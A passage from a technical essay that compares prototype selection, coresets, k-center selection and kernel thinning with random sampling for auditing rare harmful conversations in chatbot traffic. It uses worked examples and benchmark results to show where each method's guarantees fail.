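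Kim and colleagues prove the 63% guarantee for MMD-critic only under certain conditions. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the paper, lists them and asks what happens when the dataset is very large. One condition is that in a dataset of *n* items, the similarity between any two different items must be below roughly 1/*n*³ of an item's similarity to itself. For a million conversations that is about 10<sup>−18</sup>, so all of them would have to be almost totally unlike each other, and none could represent another. The algorithm may still work well on real traffic, but we can't infer that from the theorem.

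The function that produces the largest difference in averages is called the witness function. Apart from a scaling factor, its value for a transcript *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *s*(*x*, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

or the transcript's average similarity to the traffic minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A positive value means that there are too few prototypes nearby, and a negative value means that there are too many. With prototypes at 5 and 1, the three remaining conversations have these values:

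| Conversation | Similarity to traffic | Similarity to prototypes | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request at 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Love poem at 9 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Love poem at 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The love poem at 10 is a sensible criticism, since neither prototype is much like it. But MMD-critic ranks transcripts by the absolute value, so the refund request at 0 scores just as high, even though it's almost the same as a prototype the reviewers have already read. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (Williamson and Henderson, 2020) describes criticisms as the points with the largest signed values. That version seems better for an audit, since it would favor the love poem.

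MMD-critic also includes a term that rewards variety among the criticisms, the log determinant of their matrix of pairwise similarities. The term is zero when the criticisms have nothing in common and falls toward negative infinity as any two become identical. Without it, all the criticisms could come from one neglected topic.

### Learned weights and optimal transport

MMD-critic gives every prototype the same weight, 1/*k*. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, let the weights vary, as long as none is negative. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the transcript with the largest value of

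*g*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − Σ<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub> *s*(*x*, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

and then recalculates all the weights. This is the signed witness function with learned weights, so each new prototype comes from the place that the existing ones represent worst. The extra freedom costs some mathematical certainty. The objective is only "weakly" submodular, and the guarantee depends on the data, though ProtoDash no longer needs MMD-critic's restrictive condition on similarities.

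*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) selects prototypes using optimal transport, which measures how much effort it takes to turn one distribution into another by moving mass between them. Here the mass moves from the prototypes to the conversations, and each conversation receives an equal amount. Because the algorithm can choose how much mass each prototype starts with, it takes the least effort to supply each conversation from its nearest prototype. The problem then becomes facility location again, and *k*-medoids is the special case in which the prototypes come from the same data they represent. SPOT also gives each prototype a weight equal to the share of conversations it supplies. With prototypes at 1 and 9, the one that supplies the request in verse gets a weight of 0.6 and the other gets 0.4.

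If a prototype with a weight of 2% is harmful, that doesn't mean 2% of the traffic is harmful, because the other conversations near it may be fine. The weights also aren't derived from inclusion probabilities. Once the data and settings are fixed, the algorithm always selects the same transcripts, so most transcripts have no chance of being selected.

Both methods can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. This could help a team that is allowed to process all traffic automatically but can read conversations only from users who have agreed to it. The team could select the conversations it is allowed to read that best represent the rest, though whether they are representative would still depend on the embeddings.

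Both methods did well on the tests in their own papers. The usual test labels each item with the class of its nearest prototype and counts how often that label is right. When Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi increased one digit's share of a set of handwritten digits, ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than *k*-medoids at first but became much more accurate as the share grew, because it chose more examples of that digit. In the SPOT paper's test on photos of objects from four sources, greedy SPOT averaged 86% accuracy, against 73% for MMD-critic and 72% for ProtoDash. A faster version of SPOT did poorly when one class was moderately dominant, because it picked prototypes mostly from that class.

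These tests provide little evidence about rare groups. Even when one digit made up half of the data, each of the other nine made up more than 5%, over 50 times the share of overtly harmful conversations in the example deployment. An algorithm can do very well on such a test by representing the common classes.

Prototypes are also a poor way to compare one month with the next. Williamson and Henderson chose representative photos for two random sets of 250 portraits from the same collection of 1990s American yearbooks, and the two selections had no photo in common. A team that saw two such selections might think something had changed when nothing had. Williamson and Henderson propose using the same examples for every dataset and comparing only the examples' weights. Bista, Mathews and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, choose news articles that represent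 one period and differ from those of other periods. They report that MMD-critic did much worse at this, which is unsurprising because it selects examples for each period separately.

### The pilot study

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their examples help people understand a dataset. Four men took part in the pilot study, which Jitkrittum reproduces. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new image belonged to. The four conditions showed participants 100 images per species, prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, or a random selection. The last three used equal numbers of images. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions so that experience with the task wouldn't favor any of them.

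| Images shown | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 (0.80) |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 (0.28) |
| Random selection | 55% (38) | 1.31 (0.59) |
| 100 per species | 56% (33) | 1.86 (0.67) |

The participants did better with a few well-chosen images than with hundreds, which is encouraging for anyone who has to understand a large collection quickly. But four people answered 18 scored questions each, which gives only 72 answers, or about 18 per condition. Participants got roughly two more answers right when criticisms were added, and about four more right with prototypes than with random images. Kim and colleagues' own slides list only three participants.

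The study also can't show that MMD-critic's particular criticisms helped. Participants might have done equally well with randomly chosen criticisms, as one reviewer pointed out in the reviews NIPS published with the paper (2016). Sorting foxes also differs from auditing a chatbot, because the participants knew which groups existed and had to recognize typical members, while the important group in an audit may be one that nobody knows about.

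### Groups too small for a prototype

MMD-critic tries to reproduce the proportions of the traffic with a limited number of equal parts, so it has to round. Suppose that the traffic consists of two groups, and let *e* now stand for the share in the smaller one. Conversations in the same group are practically identical, with a similarity of 1, and conversations in different groups have a similarity of 0. If *m* of the *k* prototypes come from the small group, the group has a share of *m*/*k* among the prototypes instead of *e*. The large group's share is off by the same amount in the other direction, so the formula for the MMD reduces to

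MMD² = 2(*e* − *m*/*k*)²

With no prototype from the small group, this is 2*e*². With one, it is 2(*e* − 1/*k*)². The second value is lower only if *e* is closer to 1/*k* than to 0, which means

*e* > 1/(2*k*)

With 300 prototypes, the threshold is 1/600, or about 1,667 conversations in a million (0.17%). The 1,000 overt harmful conversations in the example deployment's high band make up 0.1%, so they get no prototype. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 26% of the time. The greedy algorithm doesn't help, because the threshold is higher when it has chosen fewer prototypes. The team would need more than 500 prototypes to include the group.

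The calculation is like allocating seats in a parliament. A party with 0.1% of the vote is entitled to 0.3 of 300 seats, and with only two parties, 0.3 rounds down to zero. With more parties, the outcome depends on every party's fraction. If the ordinary traffic splits into seven topics, each entitled to a whole number of seats plus 0.1, one seat is left over after the whole seats are assigned. That seat goes to the harmful group because its fraction, 0.3, is the largest, so the best set of prototypes would include a harmful conversation. The threshold of 1/(2*k*) is therefore exact for two groups but only a rough guide to real traffic, which has thousands of overlapping topics.

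It also requires conversations within each group to be nearly identical. If the similarity between harmful conversations were only 0.5, a single prototype would represent them less well, and the group would need a share of 1/(1.5*k*), or 0.22%. The groups can be somewhat similar to each other, because that shrinks the whole MMD without changing the threshold.

The embeddings may not isolate the harmful conversations. They might put all 5,000 conversations in the high band into one group, perhaps because the harmless ones are about the same subjects. That group would make up 0.5% of the total and get one or two prototypes. But only a fifth of its members are harmful, so the reviewers could easily read a harmless one and conclude that the whole group is fine.

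Learned weights remove the rounding. In the case with two groups, ProtoDash first picks an ordinary conversation and gives it a weight of 0.999, which represents the large group exactly. The value of *g* is then 0 for the large group and 0.001 for the harmful one, so ProtoDash picks a harmful conversation second and gives it a weight of 0.001. Facility location also picks a harmful conversation second, because another ordinary one would add nothing. Both methods therefore find the harmful group with two prototypes rather than 300.

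Real traffic is much less favorable, because ordinary conversations vary and representing them better nearly always adds to the score. Suppose the 1,000 harmful conversations have a similarity of 0.70 to their nearest prototype, and a prototype of their own would raise this to 0.95. In facility location, the gain is 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. Another prototype about cooking might raise the similarity of 10,000 conversations from 0.80 to 0.83, for a gain of 300. The algorithm would choose the cooking prototype first, and it might reach its limit on prototypes before choosing one from the harmful group.

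A team can also lose a small group after finding it. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi suggest choosing two or three times as many prototypes as needed and keeping those with the largest weights, which improved their results on handwritten digits. If a team selected 600 prototypes and kept 300, the harmful conversation, with a weight of 0.001, would be below the average of about 0.0017 and would probably be discarded.

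### Can criticisms fill the gap?

Kim and colleagues describe MMD-critic's prototypes as covering majorities and its criticisms as covering minorities. With two groups and no harmful prototype, reviewers who read two criticisms would see the harm. The witness value is 0.001 for the harmful conversations and −0.001 for the ordinary ones, so the signed version would choose a harmful conversation first. The absolute version has a tie, but its bonus for variety makes it take the second criticism from the group not chosen first.

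Reviewers can't tell from a witness value why a group lacks a prototype. Suppose the traffic also includes 1,100 conversations in Faroese. They too are below the threshold, and their witness value is 0.0011, slightly higher than the harmful group's. Broken text from a faulty app or thousands of copies of a school assignment could rank higher still. The reviewers can dismiss broken text in seconds, but they may need a translator for the Faroese.

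With a large dataset, the bonus for variety can also overwhelm the witness values. If a harmful conversation has a similarity of 0.1 to a criticism already on the list, adding it lowers the bonus by about 0.01, ten times as much as its witness value adds. A string of random characters that resembles nothing else would score higher, even with a witness value close to zero. The criticisms could then be mostly the strangest conversations in the dataset. A team could give the bonus less weight, but it would have to choose the weight without knowing what it was looking for.

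The criticisms in the published examples do look like outliers. When Kim and colleagues applied MMD-critic to photos of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. SPOT's criticisms for handwritten digits were also outliers. It is useful to know that a collection contains such images, but a photo can be unusual without anything being wrong with it. A NIPS reviewer objected that choosing criticisms amounts to detecting outliers, and that the paper hadn't compared MMD-critic with existing methods for doing so. In their slides, Kim and colleagues list human experiments making that comparison as future work.

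Criticisms also use up part of the reading budget. If the team sets aside 50 of its 300 reviews for them, 250 are left for prototypes, and the threshold for a prototype rises from 0.17% to 0.2%. That may be worthwhile when the harm forms a distinct group, as in the high band. But criticisms help very little with the 190 harmful conversations in the low band, such as the chat about the sick pet. Their embeddings probably lie among those of thousands of harmless conversations, where there may already be a prototype and the witness value is near zero.

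## What does a coreset guarantee?

A coreset is a small, usually weighted subset that approximates the full data on a stated class of calculations, within a stated error. Feldman (2020), in *Introduction to Core-sets*, describes it as a summary that gives approximately the same answer as the full data to every possible query. For calculations in the stated class, a coreset therefore limits how far a result from the chosen transcripts can be from the same calculation on all the traffic. An audit team may care more about this error than about the algorithms' own scores, which are what the guarantees for prototype selection concern.

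Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, give the usual definition. Each query *Q* assigns every item *x* a cost *f*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*x*), which can't be negative. A subset *C* with weights *w*(*x*) is an *ε*-coreset if, for every query in the class,

(1 − *ε*) Σ<sub>all *x*</sub> *f*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*x*) ≤ Σ<sub>*x*∈*C*</sub> *w*(*x*) *f*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*x*) ≤ (1 + *ε*) Σ<sub>all *x*</sub> *f*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*x*)

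Much of the research concerns *k*-means clustering, which represents the data by *k* points called centers. A query is then any set of *k* centers, and each item contributes its squared distance to the nearest one. With *ε* = 0.1, the coreset gives the total squared distance for any set of centers to within 10%. The best centers for the coreset therefore have a total on the full data that is at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the lowest possible.

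The full data set always meets the definition, so the hard part is finding a small subset that does. A random sample can fail badly. Bachem and colleagues imagine a data set with one point at position 1 and every other point at 0. If the query puts a center at 0, the point at 1 accounts for the entire cost. With a million points, a random sample of 300 would include that point 0.03% of the time. The rest of the time, the team would estimate the cost as zero.

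### Sensitivity sampling

The remedy is to draw influential items more often and then correct for it with weights:

1. Score each item by the largest share of the total cost that it could have under any query. This score is the item's sensitivity, *σ*(*x*) = max<sub>*Q*</sub> *f*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*x*) / Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> *f*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*x*′).
2. Draw *m* items with replacement, each time giving item *x* a chance *q*(*x*) in proportion to its score.
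3. Give each drawn item the weight 1/(*m* · *q*(*x*)).

The weights make the estimated total correct on average. Each draw produces item *x* with probability *q*(*x*) and adds *f*(*x*)/(*m* · *q*(*x*)) to the estimate, so its expected contribution is Σ *f*(*x*)/*m*. Over *m* draws, that adds up to the true total. The same argument works for any function, including one that equals 1 for harmful conversations and 0 for the rest, as long as every conversation has some chance of being drawn. A sensitivity sample is therefore a probability sample, so a team can use it to estimate prevalence, which it can't do with a set of prototypes.

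In the earlier example, five conversations lie on a line, with refund requests at 0 and 1, a refund request in verse at 5, and love poems at 9 and 10. Suppose a query is a single center, placed anywhere. The refund request at 0 has the most influence when the center is at about 8.3, where it accounts for half of the total cost. The request in verse, which is in the middle, never accounts for more than a fifth.

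| Position | Sensitivity | Chance per draw | Weight with two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0.50 | 25% each | 2.0 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.40 | 20% each | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 10% | 5.0 |

Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Scalable k-Means Clustering via Lightweight Coresets*, use this rule for any number of centers. For *n* items with mean *μ*, the chance is

*q*(*x*) = ½ · 1/*n* + ½ · *d*(*x*, *μ*)² / Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> *d*(*x*′, *μ*)²

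Half of each point's sampling probability is the same for all points, and the other half grows with the point's squared distance from the mean. The method needs only two passes through the data, but its guarantee is weaker. The permitted error is *ε*/2 times the sum of squared distances from the points to the query's nearest centers, plus *ε*/2 times the sum of their squared distances to the mean. When the query's centers fit the data very well, the first sum is small, and the permitted error can be large compared with it.

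Lightweight coresets limit the error in prevalence estimates, which is useful for audits and unrelated to clustering. Each conversation is at least half as likely to be drawn as in a uniform random sample, so its weight is at most twice what it would be in that sample. The variance of an estimated prevalence is therefore at most about twice that of a uniform sample of the same size, and the standard error is at most about 41% larger, regardless of the type of harm.

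Lightweight coresets can miss a small cluster near the mean of the data because they are least likely to draw points there, as the table shows for the conversation at the mean. *Settling Time vs. Accuracy Tradeoffs for Clustering Big Data* (2024) demonstrates this with 100,000 artificial points in clusters of different sizes. The lightweight coreset missed a cluster of about 400 points near the mean, while sensitivity sampling based on the full number of clusters found every cluster.

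### Extra draws for small clusters

With many centers, exact sensitivities are usually too hard to compute, so the standard method starts from a rough clustering and uses it to estimate them. According to *Sensitivity Sampling with Predictions for k-Means Clustering* (2026), this first clustering takes most of the computing time. Bansal, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means*, then give a conversation *x* in cluster *C* the chance

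*q*(*x*) = ¼ [ 1/(*k*|*C*|) + cost(*x*)/(*k* · cost(*C*)) + cost(*x*)/cost(all) + (cost(*C*)/|*C*|)/cost(all) ]

where |*C*| is the number of conversations in the cluster and each cost is a total squared distance to the rough centers. Adding this up over a whole cluster gives 1/(2*k*) plus half of the cluster's share of the total cost. Half of the draws are thus divided equally among the clusters, however small they are.

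This could help a lot with the overt harm in the example deployment's high band. Suppose the rough clustering has 50 clusters, and the 1,000 harmful conversations form one of them. That cluster gets an average of at least 3 of the 300 draws, or 1%, so the sample has at least a 95% chance of including a harmful conversation, compared with 26% for a random sample. If the cluster gets exactly 3 draws and its members are nearly alike, each sampled conversation will have a weight of about 333, so the team will correctly estimate that the cluster contains about 1,000 conversations.

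The rough clustering may not isolate the group, though, because a center placed among 1,000 conversations reduces the total clustering cost less than one that splits a large, varied topic. Suppose the harmful conversations share a cluster with 19,000 ordinary ones and lie twice as far from its center as a typical conversation does. The formula then gives them about 0.7 expected draws, compared with 0.3 in a random sample. At five times the typical distance they would get about 3, but distances that large are probably uncommon between embeddings of ordinary text.

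Extra draws for some conversations mean fewer for others. If 300,000 nearly identical conversations form one of the 50 clusters, they contribute almost nothing to the clustering cost, and they receive about 3 of the 300 draws instead of 90. Reviewers then read far fewer near-duplicates. But if a few of those conversations contain a harmful sentence that hardly affects the embedding, each is about 30 times less likely to be drawn than in a uniform random sample. Each would also carry a weight of about 100,000, so finding a single harmful one would raise the estimated prevalence to 10%.

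None of these benefits comes directly from the coreset guarantee. If the 1,000 harmful conversations lie twice as far from the nearest center as a typical one, they account for about 0.4% of the total cost. A subset could omit all of them and still be within 10% of the correct cost for those centers. The sampling formula gives these conversations extra draws, but another algorithm with the same guarantee might not.

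### How many items the theorems require

Three hundred reviews are also too few for the guarantee to be strong. Bansal and colleagues prove that sensitivity sampling achieves the best possible worst-case size for *k*-means, which is roughly

(*k*/*ε*²) · min(√*k*, 1/*ε*²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. For 50 clusters and an error of 10%, that is about 35,000 items. They also prove a smaller size, roughly *k*/*ε*² or 5,000 items, for data in which *k* clusters fit substantially better than *k* − 1. No coreset made of weighted input items can do fundamentally better than that, even on such data. If the hidden factors were 1, then 300 items would be enough for 50 clusters with an error of about 41%, or for 3 clusters with an error of 10%.

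The hidden factors can be large. *Approximation Preserving Coresets* (2026) proves a bound with the logarithms written out, for centers chosen from the data points. For a million conversations, 50 clusters, a 10% error and 95% confidence, it comes to about 84,000 items, not counting a constant factor. Bachem and colleagues give a formula with explicit constants in their overview of coreset constructions. With the same settings, it requires more than 100 million draws for a single query, over 100 times the number of conversations. These sizes are sufficient even for the worst possible data, and real data usually need smaller samples. But a team that draws 300 conversations can't cite the theorems as proof of accuracy.

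### *k*-center selection

A team that wants to survey unusual behavior might care less about total cost than about the conversation that its selection represents worst. *k*-center selection chooses *k* items so that the largest distance from any item to its nearest chosen one is as small as possible. This largest distance is the covering radius:

radius(*S*) = max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *d*(*i*, *j*)

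Facility location adds up the similarities of all the conversations, so a large group can outweigh a small one. The guarantee here depends only on the worst case, so a single conversation matters as much as a group of 100,000.

*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) used *k*-center to choose which images people should label for training an image classifier. Finding the best set is intractable in general, but a greedy algorithm finds one whose covering radius is at most twice the smallest possible. It starts with any item and repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything chosen so far. On the five conversations, starting from the refund request at 0, it picks the love poem at 10 and then the request in verse at 5, which *k*-medoids dropped. The first two picks have a covering radius of 5, while a best pair, such as 1 and 9, has a radius of 4.

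The factor of two follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the greedy algorithm stops with *k* items, and some conversation is at a distance *r* from the nearest of them. Each item after the first is at least *r* away from all earlier ones, because the largest remaining distance can only shrink as the set grows. The *k* items and the leftover conversation are therefore *k* + 1 conversations that are all at least *r* apart. With any *k* centers, at least two of these conversations must share a nearest center, and that center is at least *r*/2 from one of them, so no set of *k* centers can have a covering radius below *r*/2.

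Sener and Savarese also prove a bound on error. If a classifier makes no errors on the chosen items, its average loss over the full data is at most the covering radius times a constant, plus a term that shrinks as the data set grows. The constant depends on how quickly the loss and the label probabilities change with distance. They concede that zero error on the chosen items is "not an entirely realistic assumption". Even a good bound on average error can be useless when harm is rare. In the example deployment, a classifier that labeled every conversation harmless would be wrong only 0.164% of the time.

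For an audit, the main advantage of *k*-center is that it can pick up rare conversations that differ from the rest. If the overt harmful conversations are far from everything else, the algorithm will pick one even though they make up 0.1% of the traffic, and would do so even if there were only one. It is then unlikely to pick another that is nearly identical, so the reviewers won't have to read 60 versions of the same trick.

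The same rule can waste most of the reviews. Suppose 400 conversations resemble nothing else, perhaps because they contain random characters, pasted log files or a mixture of languages. If they all lie farther from everything else than the harmful group lies from an ordinary conversation already chosen, every remaining pick will go to them. Sener and Savarese address outliers with a robust version that can leave up to one item in 10,000 uncovered. For a million conversations, that is 100, too few to exclude all 400 odd conversations. The same allowance could also leave a distinctive kind of harm uncovered if it occurs 100 times.

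*k*-center selection doesn't provide an estimate of prevalence either. Apart from ties, the first item chosen determines all the others, so the conversations have no useful inclusion probabilities. Weights based on the number of neighbors would have the same flaw as SPOT's weights.

### Kernel herding and kernel thinning

Kernel methods use a different kind of coreset, which approximates averages instead of total costs. In Williamson and Henderson's definition, every function in a class must have an average over the coreset within *ε* of its average over the data. For the class of functions that MMD-critic uses, the largest difference between the two averages is the MMD.

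Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, build such a set one item at a time. After choosing a set *S* of *t* items, they add the *x* with the largest value of

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*(*x*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − (1/(*t* + 1)) Σ<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *s*(*x*, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Herding scores an item higher for resembling the traffic and lower for resembling earlier choices. MMD-critic, which Williamson and Henderson describe as a version of herding, does the same. With the similarities used earlier for the five conversations, herding begins with the request in verse and the refund request at 1, as MMD-critic does, and then takes the love poem at 10.

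The error of random sampling falls as 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, herding's error falls as 1/*m*, so twice as many items would be enough. *On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms* (2012) shows that this condition never holds for a large class of infinite-dimensional kernels, including the popular Gaussian kernel. *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) reports that the best known rate for herding with bounded kernels of this kind is 1/√*m*, the same as for random sampling.

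The fast rate can hold for simpler kernels, such as the dot product of two embeddings, though the theory doesn't specify the constant. With the dot product, the class of functions contains only weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding. Herding then guarantees that the chosen conversations have nearly the same average embedding as the traffic, which is a very weak form of representativeness.

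Dwivedi and Mackey's kernel thinning achieves the fast rate, apart from logarithmic factors, for a much wider range of kernels. It repeatedly splits the data in half, using biased coin flips that keep the halves similar, then takes the best of the resulting small sets and improves it by exchanging items with the full data. Reducing *n* items to √*n* leaves an error of about 1/√*n*, compared with about 1/*n*<sup>1/4</sup> for a random sample of the same size. For a million conversations reduced to 1,000, the errors are roughly 0.001 and 0.03, before constants and logarithms. Kernel thinning requires on the order of *n*² similarity calculations. Dwivedi and Mackey also point out that the published guarantees for MMD-critic and ProtoDash usually leave an error that doesn't shrink to zero, even as the data and the selection grow.

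A later paper makes it possible to put a number on the error for an audit. Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Generalized Kernel Thinning*, prove an explicit bound for any one function chosen in advance. To end up with 300 items, a team could draw 614,400 conversations at random and halve them 11 times. If each conversation has a similarity of 1 to itself, then with 95% probability the error in the average of a function *f* is at most

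0.041 · ‖*f*‖

where ‖*f*‖ is the function's norm, a measure of its size and of how sharply it varies.

### Is a harm label in the class?

The norm determines how much any kernel guarantee is worth. Chen and colleagues state the general rule:

| average of *f* over the traffic − average of *f* over the selection | ≤ ‖*f*‖ × MMD

Prevalence is the average of a function that equals 1 for harmful conversations and 0 for harmless ones. When self-similarity is 1, no function in the class can exceed its own norm, so the norm of this function is at least 1. The bound for 300 thinned conversations is then at least 4.1 percentage points, about 25 times the true prevalence of 0.164%. A random sample of 300 with no harmful conversations gives an upper limit of 0.99%. The theorem is therefore less informative than the rule of three when harm is rare, even under the best conditions.

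Conditions are usually worse, because harmful and harmless conversations can be very similar. For two conversations *x* and *y* with similarity *s*, every function in the class satisfies

| *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) | ≤ ‖*f*‖ · √(2 − 2*s*)

Two chats about a sick dog might differ only in the position of a decimal point in the dose. If one is harmful and the other isn't, the left side is 1, so the norm must be at least 1/√(2 − 2*s*).

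| Similarity | Norm is at least | Bound for 300 thinned items is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 0.98 | 5 | 20 points |
| 0.9998 | 50 | 205 points |
| 1 | Label not in the class | No bound from this theorem |

An error bound above 100 points gives no information, since a prevalence estimate can't be off by more than that. Dwivedi and Mackey have a result for bounded functions outside the class, which uses a modified kernel and guarantees an error close to that of random sampling. But with the same 300 items, its bound for a yes-or-no label is 124 points. The actual error could be far smaller in all of these cases, but the team couldn't prove this from the theorem.

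Sener and Savarese's bound depends on the same kind of smoothness. *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (2024) uses clusters of embeddings to estimate a model's total loss, and its guarantee also requires the loss to change gradually within each cluster. The paper calls this a weak requirement, which may be fair for training losses, but it also proves that without this smoothness one would have to examine the whole data set in some cases.

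A better embedding could make the requirement more realistic. If it placed the harmful chat about the dog far from the harmless one, the label could change gradually between them. But the team would have to know which differences matter to build it, and an embedding that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones is already close to being a risk score.

### Arbitrary labels

If the team makes no assumption about which conversations are harmful, the class contains every possible way of labeling the conversations yes or no, and no small coreset exists for it.

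Suppose a weighted subset omits some conversation *x*, and a label marks *x* as harmful and all the others as harmless. The true number of harmful conversations is 1, but the subset contains none of them, so its estimate is 0 whatever its weights are. This 100% error violates the definition for every *ε* below 1, so a coreset for all labels must include every conversation.

Sensitivities lead to the same conclusion. Under the label that marks only conversation *x*, *x* accounts for the entire total, so its sensitivity is 1. The same argument applies to every other conversation. *Generic Coreset for Scalable Learning of Monotonic Kernels* (2018) proves in general that if every item has a sensitivity of 1, only the full data set is a coreset.

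The problem remains even if the audit doesn't need to be accurate about a single conversation in a million. Suppose the team only wants a subset that is certain to include at least one harmful conversation whenever there are 1,640 of them. If the team leaves 1,640 or more unread, those could be exactly the harmful ones, so it would have to read at least 998,361. Allowing a fixed error in percentage points doesn't help either. If the team chose 300 conversations and all of them were harmless, the other 999,700 could still all be harmful, and the team would estimate a prevalence of 0% when the truth was 99.97%.

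A random sample of 300 can't be accurate for every label at once either, but an audit needs accuracy for only one. Which conversations are harmful was settled before the team drew its sample, and for any one label fixed in advance, the binomial limits hold for a random sample without any assumption about embeddings or smoothness. When labels are arbitrary, all conversations have equal sensitivity and so an equal chance of selection, which means sensitivity sampling is the same as uniform random sampling.

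## Do selected subsets beat random ones in tests?

A selected subset may work well in practice even where no theorem guarantees it. The closest large body of evidence comes from research on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score language models. Running a full benchmark takes a lot of compute. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) mentions a case in which testing one large model on one collection of tasks took 4,200 GPU hours. Researchers therefore look for a small subset of questions from which they can predict a model's score on the full set. They also have the full score, so they can measure each prediction's error.

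Some of the best-known methods choose questions based on how earlier models answered them. Anchor Points groups questions that the same models tend to get right, takes the medoid of each group and weights it by the group's size. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) added item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability. With 100 curated questions, it estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, with an average error of under 2 percentage points. For a model that gets half of the questions right, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 4 points.

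### Choosing questions by their text

An audit team usually has no record of how earlier models handled the same conversations, so the most relevant tests are of methods that choose questions by their text. Yao and colleagues tested one such method, facility location, which selects items that together resemble as much of the collection as possible. They used 18 models and 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 prompts, and chose between 70 and 200 prompts. They compared facility location with twelve other methods and with random selection.

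Their main measure is relative error. If a model's full score is 50% and the subset gives 55%, the relative error is 10%. They calculated it separately for five capabilities, including coding and mathematics, and averaged the results, so an overestimate in coding couldn't cancel an underestimate in mathematics.

| Method | Error with 80 prompts | Error with 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location on embeddings | 14.1% | 11.3% |
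| Random selection | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| *k*-means on embeddings | 25.4% | 14.1% |
| *k*-center on embeddings | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Facility location was more accurate with 80 prompts than random selection was with 200. That is a large advantage, but the standard errors for these two methods are 2 to 3 points and come from only three groups of six models. Most of the other methods did poorly. With 80 prompts, eleven of the twelve did no better than random selection, and with 200, eight of the twelve still did worse. Choosing the hardest prompts did very badly, for much the same reason that a team can't estimate prevalence by reading only the high-risk band.

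When Yao and colleagues combined all capabilities into one score, facility location had an error of 5.0% with 80 prompts and 5.3% with 200, while random selection had errors of 8.4% and 7.9%. The small drop in random selection's error is odd, because using 2.5 times as many prompts should normally cut it by more than a third.

The scoring may explain this. Yao and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight within its capability, although MMLU has 14,042 prompts and AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, has 30. They excluded benchmarks with no selected prompts from the averages. They don't describe how they drew the random prompts. If they drew them uniformly from the whole pool, a sample of 80 would include prompts from only about 18 of the 35 benchmarks on average, and the estimate would leave out the rest.

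A stratified random sample, which draws separately from each benchmark, would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't describe one. The facility location algorithm took benchmarks into account by treating prompts from different benchmarks as having no similarity. Yao and colleagues also ran it without that restriction, and it still clearly beat random selection, so the restriction can't account for the whole lead. But even the unrestricted algorithm could be better than simple random selection at spreading its choices across benchmarks, so we don't know how much of the lead would remain against a stratified sample. The researchers also embedded most prompts together with the correct answer or other grading information, which an audit team wouldn't have.

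### Where text embeddings did worse than chance

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results on four benchmarks in *CoT-Core*. They compared random selection with *k*-center, which repeatedly picks the question farthest from those already chosen, and with *k*-means, which groups the questions and takes the one nearest the center of each group. They then estimated the scores of 100 models with a plain or weighted average. The table shows the average error in percentage points for MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

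| Method | GSM8K, 1% of questions | GSM8K, 20% | MMLU, 5% | MMLU, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 8.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| *k*-means on question text | 8.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| *k*-center on question text | 6.8 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| CoT-Core | 7.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

On GSM8K, *k*-center did best with very few questions, but its advantage disappeared when Pan and colleagues replaced the average with an estimator based on item response theory and 200 earlier models. The errors at 1% were then 8.7 points for *k*-means and 8.8 for both *k*-center and random selection.

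On MMLU, both text-based methods were worse than random selection when choosing 5% of the questions and much worse when choosing 20%. The error of *k*-means rose from 1.5 to 2.5 points when the subset doubled from 10% to 20%. Random error shrinks as a sample grows, but a systematic preference for certain kinds of question doesn't average out. *k*-center has such a preference because it is designed to select unusual questions, and MMLU, which covers many subjects, probably has plenty of them.

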